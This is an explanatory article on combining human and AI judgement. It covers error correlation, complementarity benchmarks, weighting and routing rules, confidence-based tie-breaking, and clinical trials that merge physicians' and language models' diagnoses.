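# Combining human and AI judgement: error correlation, calibrated trust and human accountability

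## What is a human–AI ensemble, and when does it count as better than its members?

In a human–AI ensemble, a person and an AI system answer the same question, and a person or a rule combines their answers into one. Choudhary, Marchetti and colleagues (2023), in *Human-AI Ensembles*, borrowed the word from machine learning, where an ensemble is a set of models whose results on the same prediction problem are combined. They contrast it with specialisation, in which each side does a different part of the job. A firm uses specialisation if software screens the CVs and a manager interviews the shortlist, and an ensemble if both judge whether to hire the same candidate and the firm combines their verdicts. Ensembles are attractive because people and machines may err on different cases, so that each can correct some of the other's mistakes. Most of the evidence on whether this happens comes from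 medical diagnosis, forecasting, fact-checking and the evaluation of AI outputs.

A medical trial illustrates the parts of a human–AI ensemble. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) gave 70 US physicians written cases and a version of the language model GPT-4 that the researchers had set up for joint diagnosis. The physician and the model each listed possible diagnoses and next steps. The model then laid out where the two lists agreed and disagreed and briefly critiqued every diagnosis, and the physician gave the final answer. Physicians in one arm saw the model's list before writing their own, while those in the other arm wrote first.

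The procedure involves four jobs: generating hypotheses (here, the candidate diagnoses), checking them against the evidence, deciding, and answering for the decision. In the trial, the physician and the model both generated diagnoses, the model did much of the checking, and the physician decided. Nobody had to answer for the decision, because the patients existed only on paper. In a hospital, the physician would. This fourth job is usually called accountability, the expectation of having to explain and justify one's judgement to others and face consequences for it.

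Graders scored the answers against a rubric without knowing which study arm each came from. Physicians with conventional resources averaged 75%, those who saw the model's list before writing averaged 85%, and those who wrote before seeing it averaged 82%. The model alone averaged 87%, though its lead over the assisted physicians could be due to chance. Physicians therefore scored higher with the model's help, but there is no evidence that the combination outperformed the model alone.

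### The basic terms

An error is an answer that differs from the reference answer, such as an expert consensus or the eventual outcome of a forecast event. For estimates on a scale, the size of the error also matters, and researchers call the penalty for it the loss. Error correlation is how strongly two reasoners tend to be wrong on the same cases. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) define it in *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* as the ordinary correlation between two yes/no variables, "the human is wrong" and "the AI is wrong". At 0 the errors are independent, and at 1 they fall on the same cases. For example, two reasoners who each miss 20 cases in 100 will share about four misses if their errors are independent, but if they share all 20, the second opinion adds nothing.

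One reason a human and an AI make the same errors is that they rely on the same evidence. Information overlap is the share of the AI's information that the human already has. Correlation neglect is the mistake of treating two sources as independent when they rely partly on the same evidence. For example, a physician might take a model's agreement as independent confirmation when both relied on the same line in the notes.

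Calibration means that stated confidence matches accuracy, so 80% of the answers a source gives with 80% confidence are right. A model that is right on 70% of cases and reports 70% confidence in every answer is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help users identify which answers to doubt. A source also needs what Guo and colleagues call metacognitive sensitivity, the tendency to be more confident when right than when wrong.

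Trust is an attitude, while reliance is what a person does with advice, whether following it, adjusting towards it or rejecting it. Trust is calibrated when it matches how reliable the AI is on the case at hand, given what the person already knows. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) sorts cases by whether the human's first answer, the AI's answer and the final answer were each right. In four of the eight resulting patterns, only the human or only the AI is right at first, and the human's final answer may be right or wrong. Automation bias is relying on the AI instead of checking other evidence. It can lead a person to miss something the AI failed to flag, or to drop a correct answer for the AI's wrong one. The opposite mistake is to keep a wrong answer despite correct advice.

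Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2026), in *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*, measured how physicians used suggestions from the language model GPT-5 on hard kidney cases. In 178 instances the physician's first answer was wrong and GPT-5's suggestion was right. The physicians accepted the correction in 85 of these and did not in the other 93. Of the 69 first answers that were correct, one became wrong after the physician saw a wrong suggestion, which was the only recorded case of automation bias.

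### Augmentation and complementarity

Augmentation means that a human does better with AI than without it. Complementarity means that the human and AI combined do better than either alone on the same cases.

Suppose a human is right on 70% of cases alone and 80% with the help of an AI, while the AI alone is right on 90%. The AI has augmented the human, cutting the errors from 30 in 100 to 20. But the AI alone would have made 10, so putting the human in charge of it has doubled the errors, and the pair is not complementary. The kidney trial showed the same pattern with larger gaps. The correct diagnosis was among the physicians' top three in 37.2% of answers without AI and 57.5% with it, compared with 77.1% for GPT-5 alone.

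Augmentation is a weaker claim than complementarity because a person can achieve it without contributing anything. *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Steyvers and Kumar, 2023) points out that anyone paired with a more accurate AI can improve simply by always following it, which raises the question of why the person is there. Sometimes law or ethics requires a person, and then the unaided human is a fair comparison because the AI could never have acted alone. Where the AI could act alone, only complementarity shows that the human adds accuracy.

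*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) models an AI of growing capability and finds that complementarity is possible only if the AI becomes strong enough to help the human before it becomes strong enough to replace them. Greater overlap between the human's and the AI's information narrows this range, because the AI needs more capability to help and less to replace the human.

### Four arrangements

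A human and an AI can answer independently, without seeing each other's work, and a fixed rule can then merge their answers. For estimates, the rule can be an average; for classifications, Choudhary and colleagues mention quorum, plurality and unanimity. If one human and one AI disagree on a yes/no question, a vote is tied, so the rule needs another way to decide. It can favour one kind of mistake over the other. Campagner and colleagues describe a sceptical rule, which reports a disease only if both parties found it and can help where the disease is rare, and an alert rule, which reports the disease if either party found it and can help where it is common. The rule can also take into account how confident each party is. Telling the AI to work independently may not be enough to keep the answers independent. Everett and colleagues instructed their model to analyse each case on its own, but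 when it received the physician's list along with the case, its own list contained all three of the physician's diagnoses in 48% of the cases they sampled, compared with 3% when the model went first.

*Advice shown to a human who decides.* The person combines the AI's advice with their own judgement, without a formula. Steyvers and Kumar distinguish four timings: the advice can appear together with the problem, after the human's first answer, on request, or after a delay. This arrangement can fail in two ways. The human's and the AI's answers may have no potential for complementarity, for instance because one party is far better and their errors overlap heavily, or the potential may exist but the person may use the advice badly and miss it. To tell these apart, Steyvers and Kumar propose merging the independent answers statistically and checking whether the merged result succeeds where the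 person did not.

In *routing*, a rule decides case by case whether to use the human's answer or the AI's. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026), which studies people judging the outputs and actions of AI systems, tests three such rules. The first takes the answer with the higher calibrated confidence, the second turns to the human when the model's confidence falls below a threshold, and the third uses both confidences to estimate how likely each source is to be right. Routing can also happen before the human does any work. The AI answers the cases it is sure of and passes on the rest, which saves labour that a merging rule would require. Steyvers and Kumar describe a coarser version in which people divide the problems into types in advance, giving up control over single cases but keeping control over the division.

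*AI proposal followed by human check.* The AI produces a complete answer, and the person accepts, amends or rejects it, perhaps without forming their own view. *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026) tests such a chain for stock ordering, in which a conventional operations-research algorithm feeds a language model and a person makes the final decision on the model's proposal. On average, the full chain beat the better of the human-only and AI-only versions by 0.534 to 0.484 on the study's score. This arrangement separates generating from checking most clearly, so much depends on whether the person can recognise a wrong proposal and think of what it left out. Some cases fall between this arrangement and advice, such as the physicians who saw GPT-4's list before writing their own.

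### Two benchmarks, two verdicts

"Better than either partner" can mean two things, so two findings appear to contradict each other. Ferrario (2026), in *Tree-Based Formalization of Multi-Agent Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, proves that a pair can never achieve complementarity if its output is always one of its members' two answers, however well it chooses between them. But Shi and colleagues report that choosing perfectly would raise accuracy by more than twelve points over the better source.

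Shi and colleagues report that, on 3,957 items, committees of three people were right 62.5% of the time and the language model Sonnet 65.3%. Only the committee was right on 12.7% of items, which they call the opportunity. Only the model was right on 15.5%, which is the risk, because using the human answer on those items would introduce errors. Both were therefore right on 49.8% and both wrong on 22.0%. Someone who always picked the right answer when either party had it would score 78.0%, the oracle ceiling. This ceiling always exceeds the better source's accuracy by the smaller of the opportunity and the risk, here 12.7 points.

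Shi and colleagues measure that gain against the better of the two partners' averages over all the cases. Ferrario takes the better answer on each case and then averages, so his benchmark on these items would be the oracle ceiling. A chooser cannot beat that benchmark, because it picks one of the two answers on offer and so never does better than the better answer on any case, which means its average cannot be better either. The two benchmarks give the following verdicts on the same data, with an imagined router at 70% added for comparison.

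| | Against the better partner's average (65.3%) | Against the best answer on every case (78.0%) |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect router, 78.0% | 12.7 points better | equal |
| Imagined router, 70.0% | 4.7 points better | 8.0 points worse |
| AI alone, 65.3% | equal | 12.7 points worse |

Some pairs can pass the stricter test. If the human estimates 90, the AI estimates 110 and the truth is 100, their average beats both estimates on that case. On a yes/no question, a pair could beat both members only when both are wrong. But then they agree, and a rule that keeps any shared answer will be wrong too. Ferrario extends this to stated probabilities. Under the usual scoring rules, a probability between the two parties' figures scores no better than the one that put more probability on the truth.

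Most of the field uses the average, including Guo and colleagues and *A Bayesian Framework*. Campagner and colleagues also use it, and they prove nearly the opposite of Ferrario's result in the same terms. They show that a rule that applies only when the human and AI disagree achieves complementarity exactly when the human is right more often than wrong in the disagreements it settles in the human's favour, and likewise for the AI.

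The choice can flip the verdict on real data. In one of the clinical datasets that Campagner and colleagues reanalyse, orthopaedists looked for fractures in spinal X-rays, first alone and then with an AI's answer in view. The clinicians alone were right 79% of the time, the AI 78%, and the clinicians with the AI 88%. By the average this is a gain of nine points. But in 274 of the 288 recorded judgements, or 95%, at least one party had been right at the start, so by the casewise benchmark the pair fell seven points short. (Nor did the clinicians merely choose between two answers. They got 10 judgements right where both first answers had been wrong, and 16 wrong where both had been right.)

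From here on, complementarity means that the pair's average performance beats that of its better member. A hospital considering a human–AI pair could instead use its physicians alone or the AI alone, and average performance is what it would get from either. It cannot employ an oracle that knows in advance who is right. Ferrario does not dispute that the average suits this comparison, but he recommends the stricter benchmark for diagnosis, triage and other work where single errors matter, because a good average can hide cases where a correct answer was available and the pair did not use it. The distance to the oracle ceiling measures this loss. It seems better to report that distance separately than to build it into the definition, because nearly every pair answering yes/no questions would then fail before being tested.

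The average also has a weakness, because studies differ in what they count as "the human alone". Shi and colleagues used a committee of three, and a single rater would probably have been easier to beat. In the inventory study, the human-only condition already included the algorithm's recommendation.

### A score after the fact

Both benchmarks require the right answers, which are known only later. In *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026) set out the resulting objection that complementarity summarises how a pair did on past cases. It does not establish whether a physician with a patient in the room should follow the model, their own view or a third source, and a physician who already knew the right answer would not need the model.

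They respond by considering the process behind an answer rather than the single answer. They draw on reliabilism, the philosophical view that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually gets things right, and treat the human, the AI and the protocol between them as one such process. A track record of complementarity is then evidence that the process is reliable, which can give a patient, a manager or a regulator reason to accept what it produces.

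Ferrario and colleagues treat complementarity only as evidence of reliability. A pair can be reliable without being complementary, because a human who simply defers to a perfect AI takes part in a reliable process but cannot improve on the AI. Complementary pairs can also perform poorly, since two weak members may be only slightly better together. One of their examples is a forensic examiner who works with a speaker-recognition tool. The two nearly always agree, so pairing them gains little, and every extra round of comparison takes up scarce time and has to be defended under cross-examination in court. The laboratory's reliability depends on validated conditions of use, peer review and version control. For such settings, Ferrario and colleagues suggest subtracting the burden of the interaction from the gain, at a rate that the institution has to state and defend.

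The reply is more useful to the people who receive a pair's answers than to the human in the pair. A clinic's good record gives a patient some reason to accept its diagnoses in general. But it does not show who is right when the physician and the model disagree, and an update to the model can create a different pair that has not earned that record. Ferrario and colleagues concede both points. In a disagreement, the physician has to go by how confident each side is, how well that confidence has tracked the truth before, and whether the model has used anything the physician did not already know.

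## Why do shared errors limit what a second reasoner can add?

A second opinion improves on a first by cancelling or correcting some of its errors, so it cannot help with an error that both share. How much shared errors reduce the benefit depends on the kind of answer. Averaging two numerical estimates partly cancels errors in opposite directions. When one opinion is yes and the other is no, there is no average to take, so someone has to choose between them.

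### Averaging two estimates

Suppose a human and an AI each estimate how many patients a clinic will see next week, and neither tends to guess too high or too low overall. Let s₁ and s₂ be the typical sizes of their errors (the standard deviations), and let ρ be the correlation between the errors, which is positive when the two tend to overshoot or undershoot together. The error of their average is half the sum of the two errors. The variance of a sum is the two variances plus twice the covariance, ρs₁s₂, and halving a quantity divides its variance by four. So:

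error variance of the average = (s₁² + s₂² + 2ρs₁s₂) / 4

If two estimates each have an error variance of 1 and their errors have correlation ρ, their average has an error variance of (1 + ρ)/2. That is 0.50 when the errors are independent, 0.75 at a correlation of 0.5, and 0.95 at 0.9. At 0.9, adding the second estimate reduces the typical error (the standard deviation) by only about 2.5%.

Adding more sources does not remove the limit that shared errors impose. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that a set of dependent sources is worth only as much as a smaller number of independent ones. Broomell and Budescu, in *Why Are Experts Correlated?*, restate the formula, under which J equally good experts whose errors all correlate at ρ are worth J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ) independent experts. At a correlation of 0.5, two experts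 are worth 1.33 independent ones, ten are worth 1.82, and no number is worth more than two. Morrison and Schmittlein (1991), in *How Many Forecasters Do You Really Have?*, call it surprising that an extra correlated expert usually adds very little. Diebold, Mora and Shin (2025), in *On the Wisdom of Crowds*, likewise found that averages of professional economic forecasts become more accurate as forecasters are added, but with sharply diminishing gains.

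Broomell and Budescu also model where the correlation comes from. In their model, each expert weighs a set of cues, such as medical tests, and the resulting judgement includes some random noise. Experts agree more when the cues are correlated and when the experts weigh them alike, and less when their judgements are noisy. A low correlation is therefore not always a good sign, because carelessness also lowers it.

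### Weighting the better source more heavily

When one source is more accurate than the other, a plain average can be worse than the better source alone. With typical errors of 1 and 1.5, the average is more accurate than the better source only if the correlation between their errors is below 0.25. The obvious remedy is to give the less accurate source less weight.

Let the weaker source have weight w and the better one 1 − w. The error variance of the combination is then:

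(1 − w)²s₁² + w²s₂² + 2w(1 − w)ρs₁s₂

Setting the derivative with respect to w to zero gives the best weight for the weaker source:

w = (s₁² − ρs₁s₂) / (s₁² + s₂² − 2ρs₁s₂)

*Too similar to combine?* (Radchenko, Vasnev and Wang, 2023) credits this result to Bates and Granger (1969). The numerator is zero when ρ = s₁/s₂, the ratio of the smaller error to the larger. For errors of 1 and 1.5, that ratio is 0.67, and the table shows the results for values of ρ above and below it. The better source alone has an error variance of 1.

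| Error correlation | Best weight for the weaker source | Error variance with the best weight | Error variance of the plain average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.31 | 0.69 | 0.81 |
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.96 | 1.19 |
| 0.67 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.31 |
| 0.9 | −0.64 | 0.78 | 1.49 |

When the correlation between the two sources' errors is 0.67, the weaker source behaves like a noisy copy of the better one. If the AI repeated the human's estimate with random noise added, that correlation would equal s₁/s₂, and the AI's estimate should get no weight because it would add no information.

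When the correlation is above 0.67, the best weight for the weaker source is negative, because the two sources usually err in the same direction and the weaker one errs by more. Suppose the better source estimates 104, the weaker one 110, and the correlation is 0.9. The gap between them suggests that both are too high, so the formula moves the answer away from the weaker estimate, to about 100.

Few people could use this in practice, because the weights depend heavily on a correlation that must be estimated. In the same example, a correlation of 0.85 gives a weight of −0.39 and a correlation of 0.95 gives −1.06. Winkler and Clemen (1992), in *Sensitivity of Weights in Combining Forecasts*, give this instability as an important reason why weights that allow for accuracy and dependence tend to do poorly. Forecasters usually set negative weights to zero. Radchenko and colleagues found that a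 different cut-off often works better, but simple averaging remains hard to beat. Elliott and Liao (2025), in *Combining Forecasts*, point out that estimation error can explain this only if the possible gain from the best weights was small to begin with.

Ignoring the correlation also makes the combined judgement less accurate. Someone who assumed independence in the example would give the weaker source a weight of 0.31. If the true correlation were 0.5, the error variance would be 1.01, slightly higher than if they had ignored the weaker source. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* derives the same kind of loss for people who neglect correlation when they take advice from a weak AI.

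### When nobody knows how good the AI is

The best-weight formula requires both error sizes and the correlation, but a person using a new model on a new kind of problem may know none of them. Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, study a decision-maker who can compare the AI's estimates with their own as often as they like but does not know how closely the AI's estimates follow the truth. One of their examples is a scientist who can easily ask a language model to predict the results of many experiments but can run only a few.

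If the decision-maker knew how the AI's estimates related to the truth, any information in them that was not already in the human's estimate would help. Byun and Wilder look for a rule that works without that knowledge. However good or bad the AI is, within the range the decision-maker considers possible, the rule must do no worse than the human alone, and it must do better in at least one of those cases. If the human's and the AI's errors are uncorrelated or negatively correlated, such a rule exists as long as the AI's estimates are known to follow the truth at least a little. The rule takes the part of the AI's estimate that the human's estimate does not predict and shifts the human's answer slightly in that direction.

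When the errors are positively correlated, the guarantee also requires the covariance between them to be smaller than the lowest covariance the AI's estimates might have with the truth, multiplied by the share of the variation in the human's estimates that is error. For example, if the AI's covariance with the truth is at least 0.4 and half the variation in the human's estimates is error, the error covariance must stay below 0.2. The largest gain that can be guaranteed is proportional to the square of the margin below this limit, so it shrinks quickly as the error covariance approaches the limit. A human who makes larger errors can gain more, so Byun and Wilder describe reliance on the AI in this case as a step towards automation. They found positive correlations between human and language-model errors in real forecasting data, which makes this the relevant case.

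### Right-or-wrong answers

For yes/no questions, what matters is how often both reasoners are wrong on the same case. If their error rates are e₁ and e₂ and the errors correlate at ρ, the definition of correlation gives:

share of cases both get wrong = e₁e₂ + ρ√(e₁(1 − e₁)e₂(1 − e₂))

If a human and an AI are each right on 80 of 100 cases, both are wrong on 4 + 16ρ of them, where ρ is the correlation between their errors. Each makes 20 errors in total, so each is wrong alone on 16 − 16ρ cases, and both are right on the remaining 64 + 16ρ.

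| Error correlation | Both right | Only the human right | Only the AI right | Both wrong | Oracle ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 64 | 16 | 16 | 4 | 96% |
| 0.5 | 72 | 8 | 8 | 12 | 88% |
| 1 | 80 | 0 | 0 | 20 | 80% |

At a correlation of 0.5, both reasoners fail on three times as many cases as they would with independent errors, and they disagree half as often. Disagreement is the only warning the pair gets, because when both give the same wrong answer, nothing in their answers distinguishes the case from one that both got right.

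The oracle ceiling can be well above the accuracy a pair will achieve. If each member is right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, the ceiling is 96%, but the two answers alone cannot raise the pair's accuracy above 80%.

### Two bare votes give no gain

Suppose we know only two reasoners' answers to a yes-or-no question and how accurate each reasoner is. Suppose also that when they disagree, nothing about the case, including which of them said yes, indicates who is more likely to be right. Any rule for combining their answers must then specify what to do when they agree and whose answer to use when they differ.

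When the two reasoners agree, the rule should keep their answer. The proportion of cases where both are right, minus the proportion where both are wrong, equals the sum of their accuracies minus 1. This is positive whenever both are better than chance, so reversing the answers they agree on would create more errors than it corrected.

When they disagree, the rule can side with the human some fraction q of the time and with the AI the rest. Since it has no information about who is right, it wins q of the cases that only the human got right and 1 − q of the cases that only the AI got right. It also wins all the cases on which both were right. Adding these up gives:

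accuracy of the rule = q × (human's accuracy) + (1 − q) × (AI's accuracy)

This is a weighted average of the two accuracies, so it cannot exceed the larger one. The best rule is to follow the more accurate reasoner every time. If the two are equally accurate, every choice of q gives the same result, which is 80% in all three rows of the table. The formula does not include the correlation, so a difference in errors does not by itself improve accuracy here.

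A gain requires some evidence of who is right when the two disagree. This can be a third opinion, a laboratory test, the confidence each side expresses or even the base rate. Suppose that 30% of patients have a disease, and that the human and the AI are each right 80% of the time, independently, for sick and healthy patients alike. If the pair treats every disagreement as "healthy", it is right in 86.4% of cases. Campagner and colleagues describe this sceptical rule, which works here because a patient on whom the two disagree is still more likely to be healthy than sick.

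If a tie-breaker picks the right side in 75% of disagreements, the pair in the table would reach 88% accuracy with independent errors, 84% at an error correlation of 0.5, and 80% at a correlation of 1. Partners of unequal accuracy need a better tie-breaker. If the human is right 70% of the time and the AI 90%, with independent errors, the AI is right in 79% of their disagreements, so a tie-breaker must be right more often than that to improve on the AI. At an error correlation of 0.3, it must be right in more than 89% of disagreements, and there are fewer disagreements to settle.

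Clinical data show how hard this is for people. Clinicians and AI together were more accurate than either alone in only three of the seven datasets that Campagner and colleagues reanalysed. In the other four, the AI was more accurate than the clinicians, and clinicians who kept their own answer when the AI disagreed were wrong at least as often as they were right. When the AI is more accurate and any shared answer is kept, their condition for complementarity depends only on these disagreements in which clinicians keep their own answer.

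### Using confidence to settle disagreements

When two sources disagree, confidence is the most readily available tie-breaker, but even well-calibrated confidence isn't enough to combine them safely. Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024), in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, considered sources that are all perfectly calibrated. They proved that any strategy guaranteed to do no worse than the least accurate source must essentially always defer to the same source, except when another is completely certain. Calibration describes each source separately. Combining two safely also requires knowing how their answers relate, for example how often the human is right when the AI is 70% sure and the human disagrees. That takes a record of cases that both have answered.

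*Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2022) presents a model that learns from such a record. For the study, 145 people made 28,997 classifications, sorting distorted photographs into 16 categories such as bear, oven and bicycle and rating their confidence as low, medium or high. Five image-recognition networks classified the same photographs and gave a probability for each category.

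In the model, the human and the network each have a hidden score for every category. The correct category tends to score highest, but all the scores contain noise, and the human's noise may be correlated with the network's. The network's scores determine the probabilities it reports, while the human's produce only a chosen category and a confidence rating. The researchers fitted the model to photographs with known answers to estimate how accurate each side is, what its confidence means and how strongly the noise in their scores is correlated. For a new photograph, the fitted model calculates the most probable category from the two responses.

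The confidence ratings clearly improved accuracy. On the most distorted photographs, combinations that used only the two chosen categories were right 63.6% of the time. Adding the human's confidence raised this to 68.6%, adding the network's instead raised it to 70.7%, and adding both raised it to 72.2%. Also correcting for each side's habitual mistakes, such as confusing particular categories, raised it to 74.8%. On the least distorted photographs, all these additions together raised accuracy from 89.5% to 93.3%.

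Steyvers and colleagues also asked whether an AI's partner should be a human or a second AI. Let h and m measure how clearly the correct category stands out from the noise in the human's and the AI's scores, assuming equal amounts of noise. The accuracy of a human–AI pair rises with this quantity:

(h² + m² − 2hmρ) / (1 − ρ²)

For two equally good AIs whose scores correlate at ρ′, the corresponding quantity is 2m² / (1 + ρ′). The human–AI pair performs better when its quantity is larger. If the human and the AIs are equally good, the human–AI pair is better whenever the human is less correlated with the AI than the AIs are with each other. The fitted correlations were about 0.4 between humans and networks and between 0.65 and 0.75 among networks, so a human could be somewhat weaker than a second network and still be the better partner.

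A human with a weaker signal than an AI's can still be a better partner for it than a second AI, depending on how correlated their scores are. If the two AIs correlate at 0.7, the signal of a human whose scores are independent of the AI's must be at least 42% as strong. That threshold rises to 79% at a human–AI correlation of 0.4, and to 94% at 0.6. The data broadly agreed. In 320 comparisons that varied the networks, their training and the distortion, human–AI pairs beat both human pairs and AI pairs only where the human and the network were fairly close in accuracy. These networks were image classifiers from before the current generation of AI, so the numbers may not carry over to other tasks, but the trade-off between accuracy and correlation should.

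Subtracting m² from the same expression gives what the human adds to a single, better AI, which is (h − ρm)² / (1 − ρ²). This is zero only when ρ = h/m, the point at which the weaker numerical estimate deserved no weight. The logic of averaging applies again because votes combined with confidence are more like numerical estimates.

### Combining two mediocre reasoners

It follows that a reasoner need not be very good to be worth consulting. Choudhary and colleagues apply this argument to managers, who often face decisions, such as whom to hire, where neither people nor algorithms predict the outcome well. When neither is good enough to handle part of a decision alone, firms tend to leave all of it to people. Choudhary and colleagues argue that a firm could combine the two instead, provided that each does better than chance and they make different errors.

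When estimates are averaged, the squared error of the average equals the members' average squared error minus the diversity of their estimates, which is their average squared distance from the group's mean. The average's squared error is therefore never larger than the members' average squared error, though it can be larger than the best member's. More diversity does not always reduce the error. Suppose a pole is 5 metres long. Estimates of 5 and 6 average 5.5, a squared error of 0.25. Estimates of 6 and 8 are more diverse but average 7, a squared error of 4.

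Choudhary and colleagues attribute useful differences between human and AI judgement to information that the human has and the AI cannot get. In hiring, an algorithm can learn from thousands of CVs, while an interviewer notices how a candidate answers a question. They argue that if the interviewer also had only the CVs, some neural network could in principle match or beat any use the interviewer made of them. They therefore expect human–AI ensembles to do best when the AI has enough recorded data, and the human enough private information, for each to do better than chance. They apply this to predictions and exclude text written by generative AI, because there is no obvious way to average two essays.

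The most accurate person available may therefore not be the best partner for an AI. Suppose an AI has a typical error of 1. One manager has a typical error of 1.1 and a correlation of 0.8 with the AI's errors, while another has a typical error of 1.4 and a correlation of only 0.2. Combining the AI's estimate with the first manager's, using the best weights, reduces the error variance from 1 to 0.97. Combining it with the second manager's reduces the variance to 0.78. Even a plain average gives a lower variance with the second manager (0.88) than with the first (0.99).

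The argument is weaker when a hiring decision rests on two yes-or-no votes. If the manager and the algorithm disagree and neither provides a confidence level, the proof above applies and the firm should follow whichever has the better record. To get the benefit that Choudhary and colleagues describe, the firm would have to collect ratings or probabilities, or add a third judge.

### Is there a correlation above which no gain is possible?

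Guo and colleagues claim to have found an exact limit for every rule that uses only two yes/no answers and the confidence attached to them. According to their theorem, such a rule can achieve complementarity if and only if the error correlation is below a threshold, which is roughly equal to the reasoners' accuracy when both are equally accurate. In their example, two reasoners who are each right 80% of the time can gain only if their errors correlate below 0.8.

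The theorem does not support that illustration. A footnote limits the formula to accuracies near chance, which is 50% for a yes/no question. For two reasoners of equal accuracy a, the full formula reduces to a² / (1 − a). This gives 0.5 at chance, but it passes 1 at about 62% accuracy and reaches 3.2 at 80%. Since no correlation can exceed 1, every possible correlation falls below a threshold of 3.2. Guo and colleagues also write that higher accuracy makes complementarity harder to achieve, but a threshold equal to the accuracy would become more lenient as accuracy rose.

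A calculation shows that the supposed limit for reasoners who are each right 80% of the time is wrong. It assumes, as Guo and colleagues do, that each reasoner receives a signal with normally distributed noise and that confidence reveals the signal's strength. It also assumes that the two signals are jointly normal. For equally accurate reasoners, the best rule is to add the two signals, which amounts to following the more confident reasoner. The averaging formula then gives a gain at any correlation below 1. If the signals correlate at 0.97, the errors correlate at about 0.83, which is above the supposed limit, and the pair is right 80.2% of the time, compared with 80% for either reasoner alone.

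The same reasoning holds near chance, so the threshold cannot be a general limit for signals of this kind even there. The crucial step in the published proof is that the more confident reasoner is more likely to be right only below the threshold, but the full derivation of this step is left to an extended version.

The analysis is sounder on how the gain shrinks. For two equally accurate reasoners, the gain equals the share of cases on which they disagree multiplied by how far the tie-breaker's accuracy exceeds 50%. Correlation reduces both factors. In the example where both reasoners are 80% accurate, they disagree on 32% of cases if their signals are independent, and the more confident one is right in 76% of those. If their signals correlate at 0.97, they disagree on only 5.5% of cases, and the more confident one is right in 53% of those.

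Guo and colleagues analysed 4,000 human–AI pairs built from Steyvers and colleagues' photographs, and their own data are compatible with this gradual decline. Pairs below the calculated threshold gained 4.2 percentage points on average, while those above it gained 0.3 (95% confidence interval −0.2 to 0.8). The interval includes both zero and the small gains that the averaging formula predicts.

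## What changes when the AI proposes the hypotheses and helps to check them?

A yes/no question supplies its own possible answers. With a diagnosis or a research problem, someone must first think of the right answer, and someone must then recognise it among the wrong ones. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, studies language models that write many candidate answers and submit one, and expresses the chance of success as a product:

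chance of success = chance that a correct candidate is on the list × chance that it is picked, given that it is there

A human and an AI can share the work of proposing hypotheses and checking them. Having both propose hypotheses makes the list more complete if each thinks of some that the other missed. A second checker makes the choice among them more reliable if it wrongly accepts different hypotheses from the first.

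The two factors can differ greatly. On MATH, a collection of competition problems, the small language model Llama-3-8B-Instruct finds the right answer at least once for 98% of problems if it makes enough attempts, but its most common answer is right for only about 43%.

Asking the same generator again is a slow way to complete a list of hypotheses. Llama solves an average MATH problem on 27% of attempts, so ten attempts would produce at least one right answer for 96% of problems if all were equally hard. The measured figure is 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems. Solving those requires a generator that doesn't fail on the same problems.

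Suppose a human's list and an AI's list each omit the true hypothesis in 40% of cases. If their omissions are independent, both lists omit it in 16% of cases, so the combined list contains it in 84%. If the omissions correlate at 0.5, both omit it in 28% of cases, and the combined list contains it in 72%. The combined list also contains more false hypotheses, which makes the checking harder.

### Merging physicians' and models' diagnoses

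Zöller, Berger and colleagues tested this kind of merging in medicine in *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* (2025). Their data came from the Human Diagnosis Project, an online platform where medical professionals practise on written cases. They used 2,133 case vignettes (descriptions of a patient's symptoms, history and test results) and 40,762 differential diagnoses by physicians. A differential diagnosis is a ranked list of possible diagnoses, though some physicians may enter only one. Five language models (Claude 3 Opus, Gemini Pro 1.0, Llama 2 70B, Mistral Large and GPT-4) each listed their five most probable diagnoses for the same cases. Each case's author supplied the correct diagnosis, which an editorial board of licensed professionals vetted.

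To merge the lists, software first matched every entry to SNOMED CT, a standard medical vocabulary, so that "OSA" and "obstructive sleep apnea" would count as the same diagnosis. A diagnosis got 1 point for each list that ranked it first, 1/2 for second, 1/3 for third and so on, multiplied by a weight for the source. The diagnoses with the highest totals formed the merged list. In *Automating hybrid collective intelligence in open-ended medical diagnostics*, Kurvers, Nuzzolese and colleagues (2023) had already used this scoring, without the weights, to merge lists from people alone. In that study, merging ten people's lists raised the chance that the correct diagnosis was in the top three from 46% to 76%.

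Zöller and colleagues learned the weights from a fifth of the cases and tested the merged lists on the rest. Every source starts with a weight of 1 and gains weight when it is right, with larger gains when the others are wrong. In a group of four, a source gains 0.75 if it alone is right and nothing if all four are right. The physicians shared a single weight because many had diagnosed only a few cases.

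Ranked lists can break the tie that results when a human and an AI each give only one answer and disagree. Suppose a physician ranks pneumonia first and pulmonary embolism second, while a model ranks pulmonary embolism first and does not list pneumonia. If the two lists have equal weight, and a first place scores 1 and a second place 0.5, pulmonary embolism wins by 1.5 to 1 because the physician also listed it.

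Four of the five models did better than the average physician, and the merged list of all five did better than 85% of physicians. Adding a single physician's list still improved every model's results, with the largest gain for the weakest model and the smallest for the best. Zöller and colleagues report that one physician and one model together did better than either alone, which is complementarity with the average physician as the human benchmark.

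Groups of physicians also performed better with a model added. Even the weakest model, which was less accurate than the average physician, generally helped a little. Replacing one physician with either of the two best models raised the group's accuracy. These results held in the five most common medical specialties and for medical students.

The gains came partly from more complete lists. The models left the correct diagnosis off their lists in 34% to 54% of cases, depending on the model. An individual physician named it in 30% to 38% of those cases, most often in first place. Physicians missed it in 49% of all cases, and the models named it in 31% to 51% of those.

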